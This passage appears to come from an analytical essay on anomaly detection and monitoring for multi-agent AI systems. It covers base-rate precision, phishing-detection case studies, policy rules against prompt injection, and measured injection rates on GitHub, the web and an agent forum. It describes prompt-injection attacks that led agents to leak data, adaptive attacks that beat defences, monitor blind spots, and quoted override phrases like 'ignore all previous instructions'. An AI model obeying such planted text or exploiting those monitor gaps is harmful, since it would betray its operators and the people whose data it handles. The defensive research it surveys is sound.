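G-Safeguard's poor results on an unfamiliar type of attack partly support the objection about new attacks. BlindGuard did better, but it relies on artificially altered embeddings as well as normal examples. The altered embeddings form a second class, which turns the problem back into the kind of classification that machine learning does well. This should help detect real attacks that also move an agent's embedding a long way, but probably not those that barely move it.

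The semantic gap may be narrower for agents than for networks, because people can read the messages. Agents often state what they are trying to do, whereas an analyst has to reconstruct intent from a packet log. But reading the messages still leaves some cases unsettled, including the false bank account.

### Strange but harmless conversations

Agents can behave very oddly without anybody attacking them. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 report on the model's behaviour, describes an extreme case. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The conversations usually began with philosophy and moved on to effusive thanks. By the thirtieth turn, most had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average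 of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and had not expected it.

A detector with a baseline of office work would flag nearly all of these conversations, and every alarm would be false. Agents at work have less freedom than these copies did. When the researchers let the copies end the conversation, the copies usually did so after about seven turns, before the mystical stage. But even in automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached that stage within 50 turns.

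In one of those tests, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. The model first produced a plan for a covert network, with darknet nodes and a procedure for disguising cryptocurrency payments. Much later it wrote verses about a "gateless gate". The dangerous plan was laid out like an ordinary project plan, with a heading and numbered quantities, so a detector that measures style would probably have scored the verses as more anomalous.

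Something similar happened in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), where an agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices and another, called Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. The two discussed strategy in their own channel, and staff sometimes came in to find that the agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". An alarm would have had some value, because the agents were wasting time and Anthropic later changed their instructions to stop it. But it would have been a false alarm if staff had taken it as a warning of manipulation.

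The manipulation that worked in Project Vend looked ordinary. While Claudius was holding a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed, falsely or at least without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Messages about votes would be expected from a baseline during a vote. Claudius believed the claim. After a proposal to change the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control. These messages came from staff who were testing the system for fun, but another agent could have sent the same claim.

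An operator could add an exception for mystical talk, but it would soon be out of date. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 32% of open-ended conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 ended in the mystical state, and none did from the 4.5 generation onwards. Later models developed other habits:

| Model | Common ending when two copies talk freely | Share of conversations |
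|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Cosmic affirmations and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of why the conversation cannot end | 55% |

The average number of emoji per conversation ranged from 0.2 for Opus 4.5 to 1,306 for Opus 4.1. A company that set an alert limit using one model could get many false alarms after switching to another, even if its agents' work stayed the same.

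A person can easily dismiss these endings, and a language model could probably dismiss most of them too. More ordinary false alarms are likely to take more work to resolve. For example, if an agent suddenly asks for twice as many records because its user has a deadline, somebody would have to find the user and ask about it.

### Whether practice has changed since 2010

There is little published evidence that anomaly detection has become more widely deployed since Sommer and Paxson described the networks of 2010, although its defenders can reply that it has. In 2017, *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Networking* still found few practical uses of machine learning in working networks, particularly for intrusion detection, and gave much the same reasons as Sommer and Paxson.

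*Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* (2022) answers them directly. Researchers have developed methods for recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data, and manufacturers now use machine learning to find defects, for example on car assembly lines, where mistakes are also expensive. This is a good reply to the claim that machine learning cannot find anything new, but a weaker one about security. Manufacturing defects don't adapt to avoid detection, as attackers do, and an inspector who doubts an alarm can measure the part. The paper concludes only that the new methods may help to identify unknown attacks, and gives no example of a network that relies on them.

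More recent evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites studies of practitioners that found low adoption of AI and machine learning. The studies attributed this to problems much like those raised in 2006 and 2010: unreliable alarms, and models that nobody could test well enough for a high-security setting.

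High scores in research are not evidence that a detection method has been adopted. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that many studies report near-perfect detection on public test data, and warns that misleading evaluations can create false confidence.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a deployment. Sommer and Paxson looked for machine learning in network intrusion detection. A company that raises an alarm when an employee downloads ten times the usual amount of data is also using a baseline, but a survey of machine learning might not include it. Such simple alarms could be widespread, and AWS recommends several for agents. Recommendations from cloud providers suggest some demand, but they don't show how many operators use these alarms or how many attacks the alarms catch.

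Snort's popularity does not prove that pattern matching was good enough. According to the Stanford slides, which date from the early 2010s, the median time between a breach and its discovery was more than 300 days, and outsiders discovered 61% of attacks. Most operators in those years relied on patterns of known attacks, and many intruders evidently went unnoticed for most of a year. The sceptics have good evidence that baselines were hard to use on open networks, but operators still needed a way to detect attacks that known patterns missed.

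## The case for a limited role: anomaly scores beside other safeguards

A more modest view, between these two positions, treats an anomaly score as weak evidence. The score becomes useful when the monitor looks for one kind of attack and a person, a slower check or a fixed rule decides what happens next. The best support for this view comes from company email rather than from AI agents. Employees, like agents, send each other requests, documents and links, and an attacker who takes over one account can write to everyone else as a trusted colleague.

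### Ten alerts a day

In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) looked for targeted phishing at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In these attacks, someone poses as a trusted sender and emails an employee a link to a fake login page that steals the employee's password. The laboratory supplied logs of 372.5 million emails from nearly four years, and records of web visits and logins. To protect privacy, the researchers did not see the text of the emails.

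An ordinary baseline would have produced more alarms than the laboratory's analysts could handle. About 40% of sender names appeared on only one email, so a new name meant little. Even among names with more than 100 emails, half had used several addresses, and an alarm for every new address would have gone off 1.3 million times. Earlier detectors that profiled each sender's habits wrongly flagged at least 1% of harmless emails, which at this laboratory would mean more than 2,500 false alarms a day.

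Ho and colleagues started instead from the two things an attacker has to do, which are to gain the employee's trust and then get the employee to visit a website the attacker controls. They kept only emails in which somebody had clicked a link, about 2 million in all, and computed just four numbers for each click. Two describe the website: how often employees had visited it before, and how long before the email arrived they first visited it. The other two describe the sender and depend on the attacker's disguise. To catch a hijacked account, the detector looks for emails sent after someone logged in to the account from a new internet address. It then counts how many employees had ever logged in from that address's city, and how often the account's owner had.

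The detector ranks the clicks by a simple score:

score of a click = number of other clicks that it equals or exceeds in suspicion on every measure

The invoice company could rank payments in the same way. A fraudster who forges an invoice from a regular supplier has to name a new account. So the company might count earlier payments to the account and earlier payments to the same supplier at other accounts. A payment is more suspicious the lower the first count and the higher the second.

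| Payment | Earlier payments to this account | To the supplier's other accounts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice from a regular supplier | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| First invoice from a new supplier | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Supplier that uses two accounts | 12 | 30 | 2 |
| Regular supplier, usual account | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest supplier, usual account | 900 | 0 | 0 |

The forged invoice ranks first, with a score of 4. A detector that measured distance from the average would instead rank the largest supplier first, because 900 payments is unusually many. But a genuine supplier that had just changed banks would get the same score as the forged invoice, so someone still has to phone the supplier to check.

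Standard anomaly detectors failed at the laboratory for much the same reason. With the same four numbers and the same alert budget, three common methods found only 3 or 4 of 19 known attack campaigns, while the detector that Ho and colleagues designed found 17. To find 17, the best of the three would have had to raise 91 alerts a day and the worst 2,455. One of the three flagged employees who had logged in from a nearby town where many of their colleagues lived, just because the counts were so high.

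The laboratory's security team said it could easily handle ten alerts a day, and that became the detector's budget. The detector allots two of these to hijacked accounts, four to forged names and four to invented identities. Every night it ranks the past month's clicks and keeps enough of the most suspicious to fill 30 days of alerts, which for hijacked accounts means 60 clicks. A new click raises an alarm if it matches or exceeds at least one click on that list on every measure of suspicion. The threshold therefore depends on how much time the analysts have, and nobody needs to guess how unusual an attack will be.

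Over the 1,232-day test, the detector caught both campaigns that used hijacked accounts, as well as two successful attacks that the laboratory had never noticed. One of the two campaigns it missed had put its fake login page on Dropbox, a file-sharing site that employees visited often. On a sample of 100 days, the median was seven alerts a day. At that rate the whole test would have produced about 8,600 alerts, or some 500 for each campaign caught. The analysts could handle this volume because they could dismiss 98% of alerts in about two seconds each by glancing at the subject, sender and link.

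The figure of 17 out of 19 probably overstates the share of campaigns the detector catches. The laboratory's own records contained only seven of the campaigns, and the detector caught six of those. Staff found the other 12 by reviewing alerts from earlier or offline versions of the same detector, so the total could easily be missing attacks that don't show up in its four numbers.

### Phishing from a colleague's account

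In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied only phishing from hijacked accounts, which closely resembles a compromised agent writing to its peers. The email comes from a colleague's real account, so it passes any check of the sender's identity, just as a compromised agent's messages carry valid signatures. They used 113 million emails from 92 organisations, all customers of Barracuda Networks, a security company whose staff took part in the research.

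Between April and June 2018, 95% of the hijacked accounts that users reported had sent phishing emails to at least 25 people. The detector therefore counts an email's recipients and compares them with the groups that employees had written to in the past month. It also checks how popular the linked website is worldwide and searches the text for about 150 phrases common in phishing. The website's popularity and the number of recipients account for three quarters of the weight in the detector's decisions, and the phrases account for 6%.

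This detector is only partly a baseline because it needed labelled examples, which supporters of baselines hope to do without. It learned to separate reported attacks from harmless emails, with 200 harmless emails for each attack.

From July to October 2018, Ho and colleagues ran the detector on 87 million emails. It caught 96 of 110 known incidents, including 49 that no user had reported. It also raised 316 false alarms, so 23% of its alarms were correct. It raised about three alarms a day across all 92 organisations, and 44 organisations had no false alarms in the four months.

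Most of the known attacks were crude. Only 7% of incidents involved an email about something specific to the recipient or the company, such as its 25th anniversary, and most attackers wrote to more than 100 people. An attacker who wrote to two people in the finance department would have a normal number of recipients. If neither reported the email, the attack would probably also be missing from the 110 incidents.

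Timing features turned out to be nearly useless, although Denning's example of an intruder who logs in at an odd hour suggests checking when an email was sent. Only 18 of 180 incidents fell outside the hours in which the account's owner normally wrote, and another 15 came from accounts that had been silent for a month. Asking the sender was not a reliable safeguard either, since 27 of the 107 attackers who received replies wrote back to reassure the recipient. A compromised agent could confirm its own request just as easily.

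Counting recipients should work for agents too, at least where many agents can message each other and an attacker wants to spread an instruction widely. Looking for rare web addresses should also work, for example when one agent asks another to send data to a site that no agent has used before. Neither would help in the invoice system, where the reading agent writes only to the checking agent. The useful features there are the ones in the table, and someone who understands payment fraud has to choose them.

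### Cheap filters before costly analysis

At the laboratory, people took the quick second look at each alert. Google sells a service for AI agents in which software does so. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models scan the logs of agents' sessions and pick out unusual ones.
2. A costlier analysis reads the flagged sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains why in plain language. Google Cloud says elsewhere that the service uses a language model as a judge.
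3. The most detailed analysis goes through individual tool calls in the session, including their parameters and the state of the agent at each step.

The anomaly score here determines only which sessions go to the next layer. A false alarm from the first layer uses some computing but none of an analyst's time, so its threshold can be low. But sessions that the first layer scores as normal presumably never reach the judge. If so, the whole service can't catch a larger share of attacks than the first layer flags. A well-disguised message, like the summary of the forged invoice, would have to be statistically unusual before the judge evaluated its meaning.

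The service analyses logs after the event, so it doesn't slow the agents down, but it can't stop a payment. It also needs the full text of prompts and replies, so it would not suit the two hospitals that want to keep their agents' messages private. By default it looks for misused tools, abused privileges, failures that spread from agent to agent, agents that abandon their role, and runaway use of computing. Customers have to request access, and Google Cloud gives no detection or false-positive rates.

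In *Building secure multi-agent systems on Google Cloud*, Kannan, Sizemore and Herriford show where such a service would sit in a three-agent system that handles warranty claims. One agent reads the customer's complaint but has no access to customer records. Another looks up the purchase but cannot ship anything, and a third arranges the replacement. A gateway checks each sender's identity and permissions before it forwards a message. Before the database query runs, ordinary code rejects any serial number that isn't exactly 12 letters and digits.

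Anomalies play a small, well-defined role in this design. If the agent that looks up purchases finds mismatched details or an unusual claims history, it marks the claim "Suspicious", and fixed code sends it to a fraud specialist. A missed anomaly does limited harm because a person must also approve replacements for unmarked claims. Google's anomaly service runs in the background as a further check. The design is a worked example from a company that sells the parts, and Kannan and colleagues report no tests of it under attack.

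### Rules outside the model

Most of the protection in the warranty system comes from its permissions, which work whether or not anyone notices an attack. Before a tool call runs, a program outside the language model checks it against a written policy and blocks it if the policy does not allow it. In the invoice system, a rule might let the paying agent send money only to accounts in a register that no agent can edit. The payment to the fraudster would then fail even if all three agents accepted the invoice and no alarm went off.

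Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested such rules on two small versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024. The agents had 13 tasks and 12 tools, and read material containing planted instructions. Under the strictest rules, which tie permissions to the user's current task, the smaller model tried to carry out the attacker's action in 64% of 156 runs and the larger one in 84%. The rules allowed the action in 1.3% and 7.7% of runs, respectively.

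How well rules block attacks depends heavily on how carefully they are written. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 attack variants that would work without a defence, such as adding an extra recipient to an email or using a web address that resembles a permitted one. A plain list of allowed tools would have let 27 through, simple checks on the details of each call 18, more careful checks 6, and the strictest rules 1.

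Detectors sometimes did better than rules in these tests. When Aljumaily and colleagues marked untrusted text and added a language-model detector, the larger model never obeyed the attacker, compared with 7.7% of runs under the rules, though the smaller model obeyed in 12%. But these attacks were fixed in advance. Attackers who adapted to 12 published defences of this sort, which try to recognise or resist malicious text, beat most of them more than 90% of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

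Narisetty and colleagues tested whether rules hold up better against an adapted attack. They used Progent, which checks every tool call against a policy, on simulated banking, messaging and office tasks. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then tried to fool the language model that updates Progent's policy by disguising the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that the disguise may simply have made the instruction less forceful. They used one weak model, one type of adapted attack and eight tasks from each application, and consider the result consistent with rules being harder to beat, but not enough to establish that they are.

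In the same test, the rules reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The weak model, which also had to write the policies, probably explains part of this.

If a language model chooses the policy, an attacker can also try to manipulate that choice. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) compares ideal policies, fixed before the agent reads any planted text, with policies that a language model selects. No adapted attack succeeded against the ideal policies. When a model selected the policies, attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios, but in none of the other three sets of tasks.

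### When every agent follows the rules

Rules that protect each agent separately can leave a gap between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap in CaMeL, which splits an agent between two language models. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program of steps. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools, so an instruction in that text cannot add a step to the program.

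In one test, three CaMeL agents had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The agent that queried the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. A rule about who could receive data might have stopped the email, but the agents had none.

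The remedy was to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. Across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. Few attacks therefore succeeded through the gap in these tests. Separate channels made the agents somewhat less useful, though Peters-Gill and colleagues found the loss modest for the strongest models.

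Systems that track untrusted data have another problem as they grow. When an agent summarizes an outside invoice, the summary also counts as untrusted, and so does everything that later agents derive from it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulations, how much usefulness the systems lost depended strongly on how many agents there were, how they were connected and which tools they had.

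Some jobs require untrusted data to influence important actions. The invoice system, for example, exists to turn documents from outside into payments. The register of approved accounts solves most of this problem, but suppliers sometimes change banks, and somebody has to decide which requests to update the register are genuine. The email studies suggest that an anomaly score can do a narrow job like ranking those requests by how suspicious they are.

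Rules also do little about false statements. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, permitted actions with bad content still got past the strictest rules, such as an authorized report that contained falsehoods. In a simulation, requiring a person to approve even fairly minor actions once the agent had read outside text cut the remaining harm by 62%. With human approval but no rules, a compromised model that kept requesting approval got a severe action approved in every run. The simulated reviewers were based on mathematical assumptions, so the percentages are less informative than the finding that human review helped when rules had already removed the worst actions. An anomaly score could perhaps narrow down which actions people review, though Aljumaily and colleagues did not test one.

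### What each side gets right

On this view, supporters of baselines are right that defenders cannot foresee everything. The laboratory's detector found two successful attacks that its staff had missed, and the 2019 detector found 49 that no user had reported. Unusual activity can also point to gaps in written rules. But supporters have to stop hoping that a general description of normal traffic will reveal whatever is new. Both email detectors looked for one kind of attack whose basic steps the researchers already understood. They could recognise a new campaign, but would have missed a fraud that involved no link.

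The sceptics are right on more points. Standard anomaly detection failed on the laboratory's email much as Sommer and Paxson would have predicted, and the successful detectors were designed by starting from the attack, as Gates and Taylor advised. Paxson co-authored both email studies. The remaining disagreement is about whether a score that is usually wrong is worth using at all. At the laboratory it was, because checking an alert took seconds and a stolen password could do lasting damage.

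For agents, the value of an anomaly score also depends on what the other safeguards miss. If strict rules already block nearly every harmful action, a score is worth adding only if it catches false reports, unusual requests to change the rules, or mistakes in the rules. Neither the email studies nor the tests of rules measured how many such cases a score would catch.

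## How rare manipulation is, and how often an alarm is right

An anomaly score is of little use if nearly all its alarms are false. The share of false alarms depends on how rare attacks are as well as how good the detector is, and most of the tests described so far contained far more attacks than an operator would normally see.

Suppose a monitor checks N messages. If the base rate is b, the traffic contains b × N manipulated messages, and a detector with detection rate d raises d × b × N correct alarms. The other (1 − b) × N messages are harmless. With a false-positive rate of f, they cause f × (1 − b) × N false alarms. Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, so N cancels out:

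precision = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that manipulation caused an alarm, which depends partly on how common manipulation is. On the poisoned database, where half the runs were attacks, 72% of the alarms from Solomon and colleagues' embedding detector were correct. If only one run in 100 had been an attack, 2.5% of its alarms would have been correct.

### Axelsson's small network

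People tend to overlook how rare something is when they judge the evidence for it, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates this with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

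Axelsson then applied the same reasoning to a small computer network with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day and that attackers attempt two intrusions a day. He estimated that each attempt affects 10 records, based on an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in logs. That makes 20 suspicious records in a million, a base rate of 0.00002. He treated every 10 records as one event, so the detector judges 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

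| Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Missing three intrusions in ten lowers precision by only eight points. Raising the false-positive rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 makes almost every alarm false, even though that rate still sounds low. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detector can achieve. He advised designers to compare the number of false alarms with the expected number of intrusions, not the number of harmless events.

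The longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares this requirement with published test results. The two statistical anomaly detectors it covers had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. On Axelsson's network, between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of the weaker systems' alarms would have been right. Two methods that learned from programs' system calls came close to the requirement, which fits the earlier evidence that single programs behave more regularly than people or networks.

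Axelsson called his base rates subjective and wanted somebody to measure them. He also thought that proving detectors could never meet the standard would take as much further work as showing that they could. But he expected the problem to persist, because faster computers write more log records and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly. Likewise, if a company doubles its agents' traffic and the number of attacks stays the same, the base rate halves.

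### A hundred thousand messages a day

Consider a company whose agents exchange 100,000 messages a day, 10 of them manipulated. The base rate is one in 10,000. A detector that catches 90% of the manipulated messages raises nine correct alarms a day, and the rest depends on its false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
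| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would raise the precision in the first row only from 0.9% to 1.0%. About half the alarms are right when the false-positive rate equals the base rate multiplied by the detection rate, which is 0.009% at 90% detection.

None of the agent detectors described so far has shown a false-positive rate near that. The word-count check in the invoice example, with its threshold of three standard deviations, would raise about 270 false alarms a day at this company even if message lengths followed a bell curve. SAIGuard's false-positive rate is probably about 1%, so its precision would fall from 98% in the test with false memories to about 1% on the company's traffic.

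An alarm that is right 0.9% of the time still carries information. Bayes' theorem has a second form, in terms of odds:

odds of manipulation after an alarm = odds before × (d ÷ f)

For the detector in the first row, d ÷ f is 90, so a flagged message is about 90 times as likely to involve manipulation as a message picked at random. A person or a second detector that looks only at flagged messages has about 1,000 to check instead of 100,000. Whether these checks are worthwhile depends on the resources each one takes, which the next section discusses.

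A detector that looks for one kind of attack can have a much lower false-positive rate. Ho and colleagues' detector for phishing from hijacked accounts raised about one false alarm for every 275,000 emails. That is lower than Axelsson's one in 100,000, although he counted log events rather than emails. Most of the detector's alarms were still wrong, because hijacked accounts were so rare. The detector also needed labelled attacks, so its results don't show that a baseline alone could do as well.

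### Messages, sessions and whole runs

A false-positive rate means little without the unit it refers to. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and agents complete a job in a session of 100 messages. If the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless session raises at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

An operator who stops a session whenever an alarm goes off would stop most of the company's legitimate work. To limit false alarms to 1% of sessions, the false alarm rate per message would have to be about 0.01%.

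Counting sessions instead of messages also raises the base rate, but precision barely improves because the false-positive rate rises almost as much. Suppose the company's 100,000 messages form 1,000 sessions and the 10 manipulated messages fall in different ones. Then 1% of sessions contain an attack, whereas only 0.01% of messages are manipulated. The detector would raise an alarm in nearly all 10 of the attacked sessions and in about 630 of the 990 harmless ones, so its precision would be 1.5%, compared with 0.9% for messages.

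Longer units help when an attack leaves several traces. Suppose all 10 manipulated messages belong to one session, and the detector raises an alarm only after flagging at least five messages in a session. The detector would almost certainly catch the attack, and only about one harmless session in 290 would reach five flags by chance. On an average day there would be one correct alarm and three or four false ones. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent, and real errors tend to cluster. A session about an unfamiliar subject, or with an agent that has just switched to a new model, could easily produce five flags without any manipulation.

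Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem. A designer has to decide how much data a detector may examine before an undetected intrusion counts as a miss, and he thought the amount should depend on the type of detector and attack. His calculation assumes ten records per intrusion, which suits an intruder who gets in quickly. He acknowledged that someone using a stolen account for weeks would leave many more traces, so his calculation probably underestimates detectors that look for changes in a person's behavior over time.

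### Precision of two detectors for agents

Few studies of agents recalculate precision for a realistic base rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) does so for silent failures, in which an agent leaves a customer's airline or retail request unfinished but reports no error. These are ordinary faults rather than manipulation, but the detector uses a baseline learned only from runs known to have succeeded.

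It combines three signals: how far the model's internal state lies from its usual state, how far the text of the run lies from that of successful runs, and whether a tool returned an error. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would raise an alarm. The detector then caught 63% of the failures, and 98% of its alarms were right. However, 144 of the 165 runs had failed, a failure rate of 87% that the authors say no real deployment would match. They recalculated the precision for lower rates:

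| Share of runs that fail | Precision with 10% false positives | Precision with 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 87% (the test) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Failures are presumably much more common than manipulation. If one run in 10,000 were manipulated and the detector spotted manipulation as well as it spots failures, about one alarm in 1,600 would be right. Naagarajan and Streif advise operators to set the threshold according to how many alerts their staff can handle and to use the score to rank runs for review, as the analysts did at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

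*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on coding agents that depart from their assigned task in harmful ways, such as by sending out secrets or installing a back door. Each detector saw one step at a time. The best was a judge running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It caught 95.4% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. Felicia and colleagues calculated that if 8.1% of runs were harmful, 60% of alarms would be correct. If only 0.1% of runs were harmful, about one alarm in 60 would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

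A set of 847 fixed patterns did far worse. It caught 86% of the harmful runs but flagged 78% of the clean ones, so its precision at the 8.1% base rate was 0.089, compared with 0.081 for picking runs at random. Felicia and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the patterns for cases that looked clear and the judge for the rest. This version still flagged 44% of clean runs, because the patterns could raise an alarm without the judge's review. Google's service for AI agents avoids this problem because its lightweight first layer only selects sessions for closer analysis.

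The 5.6% is a rate per run, and runs lasted about 13 steps on average. If the judge's errors were independent across steps, it would wrongly flag roughly one harmless step in 220 and 36% of harmless 100-step runs. A detector that seems acceptable on short tasks could therefore interrupt a large share of long ones.

The figure also comes from six false alarms on 108 clean runs. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%, which would put precision between about 0.4 and 0.75 at the 8.1% base rate. Small tests cannot establish the very low false-alarm rates needed when attacks are rare. Even a detector with no false alarms on 108 clean runs might have a true rate of nearly 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms.

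Felicia and colleagues chose to make harmful runs 8.1% of their test set, a share they describe as realistic. They justify it as low compared with failure rates in other studies, but some of those studies set out to provoke failures. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict an agent's unethical action from its earlier, harmless-looking steps, uses a similar figure of 8%. That is roughly the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, and the paper acknowledges that it is only the closest available substitute for how often agents misbehave.

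Even at 8%, no monitor in the paper's realistic test both caught at least three quarters of the unethical runs and had a precision of at least 70%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical runs. Gemma3-27B, a smaller open model from Google, missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its alarms would have been wrong.

### Measured rates of manipulation

A few researchers have counted attacks on agents in public places, and their results vary widely. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports a rate at the low end. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million items on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes. Many projects there have agents that read incoming bug reports, which anyone with an account can file. They looked for text that the website hides from people but that agents receive in full, and found 43 attacks,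 about one in 3.3 million items. They excluded attacks in visible text, so the true rate is probably higher.

The base rate also varies widely between projects. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic (a search software company). An agent that reads bug reports for a famous project therefore faces a much higher base rate of attacks than one that works for an obscure project.

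In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages on the open web, about eight per million. They searched for nearly 4,000 known phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions", and then checked the matches. More than half of the matches were something else, such as tutorials about these attacks. Website operators had placed 81% of the genuine instructions on their own sites, often to disrupt or identify AI systems that collect their content. Whether these count as manipulation depends on the definition.

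Rates are far higher on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counted 506 prompt injections in 22,614 posts and comments from the forum's first three days. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched nine days of content for text matching the patterns of seven kinds of attack. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs had a language model sort posts by type of harm, and a security expert then checked those the model labeled malicious. Two other studies, *Behind the Prompt* (2026) and *Form Without Function* (2026), used broader categories.

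| Study | What it counted on Moltbook | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompt injections | about 0.1% |
| *When Agents Talk* | Malicious posts, such as attempts to steal passwords | 1.5% |
| Simula | Prompt injections | 2.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | All seven kinds of attack | about 4% |
| *Behind the Prompt* | Posts with adversarial content | 12.8% |
| *When Agents Talk* | Manipulative posts, such as those using false authority or urgency | 12.9% |
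| *Form Without Function* | Toxic, manipulative or malicious items | 27.6% |

The highest share is more than 200 times the lowest, mostly because the studies counted different things. Counts can differ widely even within a single study. Zhang and colleagues classed about 590 items as prompt injections, but a separate scan of the same data found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, such as "ignore previous instructions". 10a Labs warns that its own manipulative category may be too broad.

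The rate also changed quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks fell from 20% of content on the second day to about 4% soon afterwards. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* reports that manipulation dominated at first, then spam and cryptocurrency posts increased. One account produced 86% of the manipulative content in Simula's first sample. An average over such traffic is a poor estimate of the rate in any particular hour. The share of alarms that are right could fall from most to almost none when that account leaves.

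Instructions from one agent to another are also routine on Moltbook. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found language that could prompt other agents to act in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. A detector that treated every such instruction as a sign of attack would flag nearly a fifth of those posts.

The same detector can be useful in one of these places and useless in another. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, 67% of its alarms would be right at Simula's rate of manipulation, compared with one in 37,000 at the rate on GitHub.

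None of these rates comes from agents working inside a company. The invoice system is less exposed than a public forum like Moltbook, but an attacker stands to gain more from it. Some companies may have useful records of attacks on their own agents, but they have little reason to publish them. Felicia and colleagues, some of whom had monitored coding agents at work, could not release the logs and considered genuine incidents too rare for statistics anyway. Until someone publishes rates for company agents, operators have to calculate precision for a range of base rates, perhaps from one in 100 to one in a million.

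### Checking only risky actions

Supporters of monitoring can reply that nobody has to check every message. Most messages in a company's systems could do little harm even if manipulated. An operator could run the detector only when an agent is about to pay someone, delete data, change permissions or send information outside the company.

Suppose 1,000 of the company's 100,000 daily messages request such an action, and eight of the 10 manipulated messages are among them. If the detector checks only those 1,000, the base rate rises from 0.01% to 0.8%. With the same detection rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 1%, the detector raises about seven correct alarms and 10 false ones a day, a precision of 42%. It catches 72% of all manipulated messages instead of 90%, but raises about 990 fewer false alarms a day.

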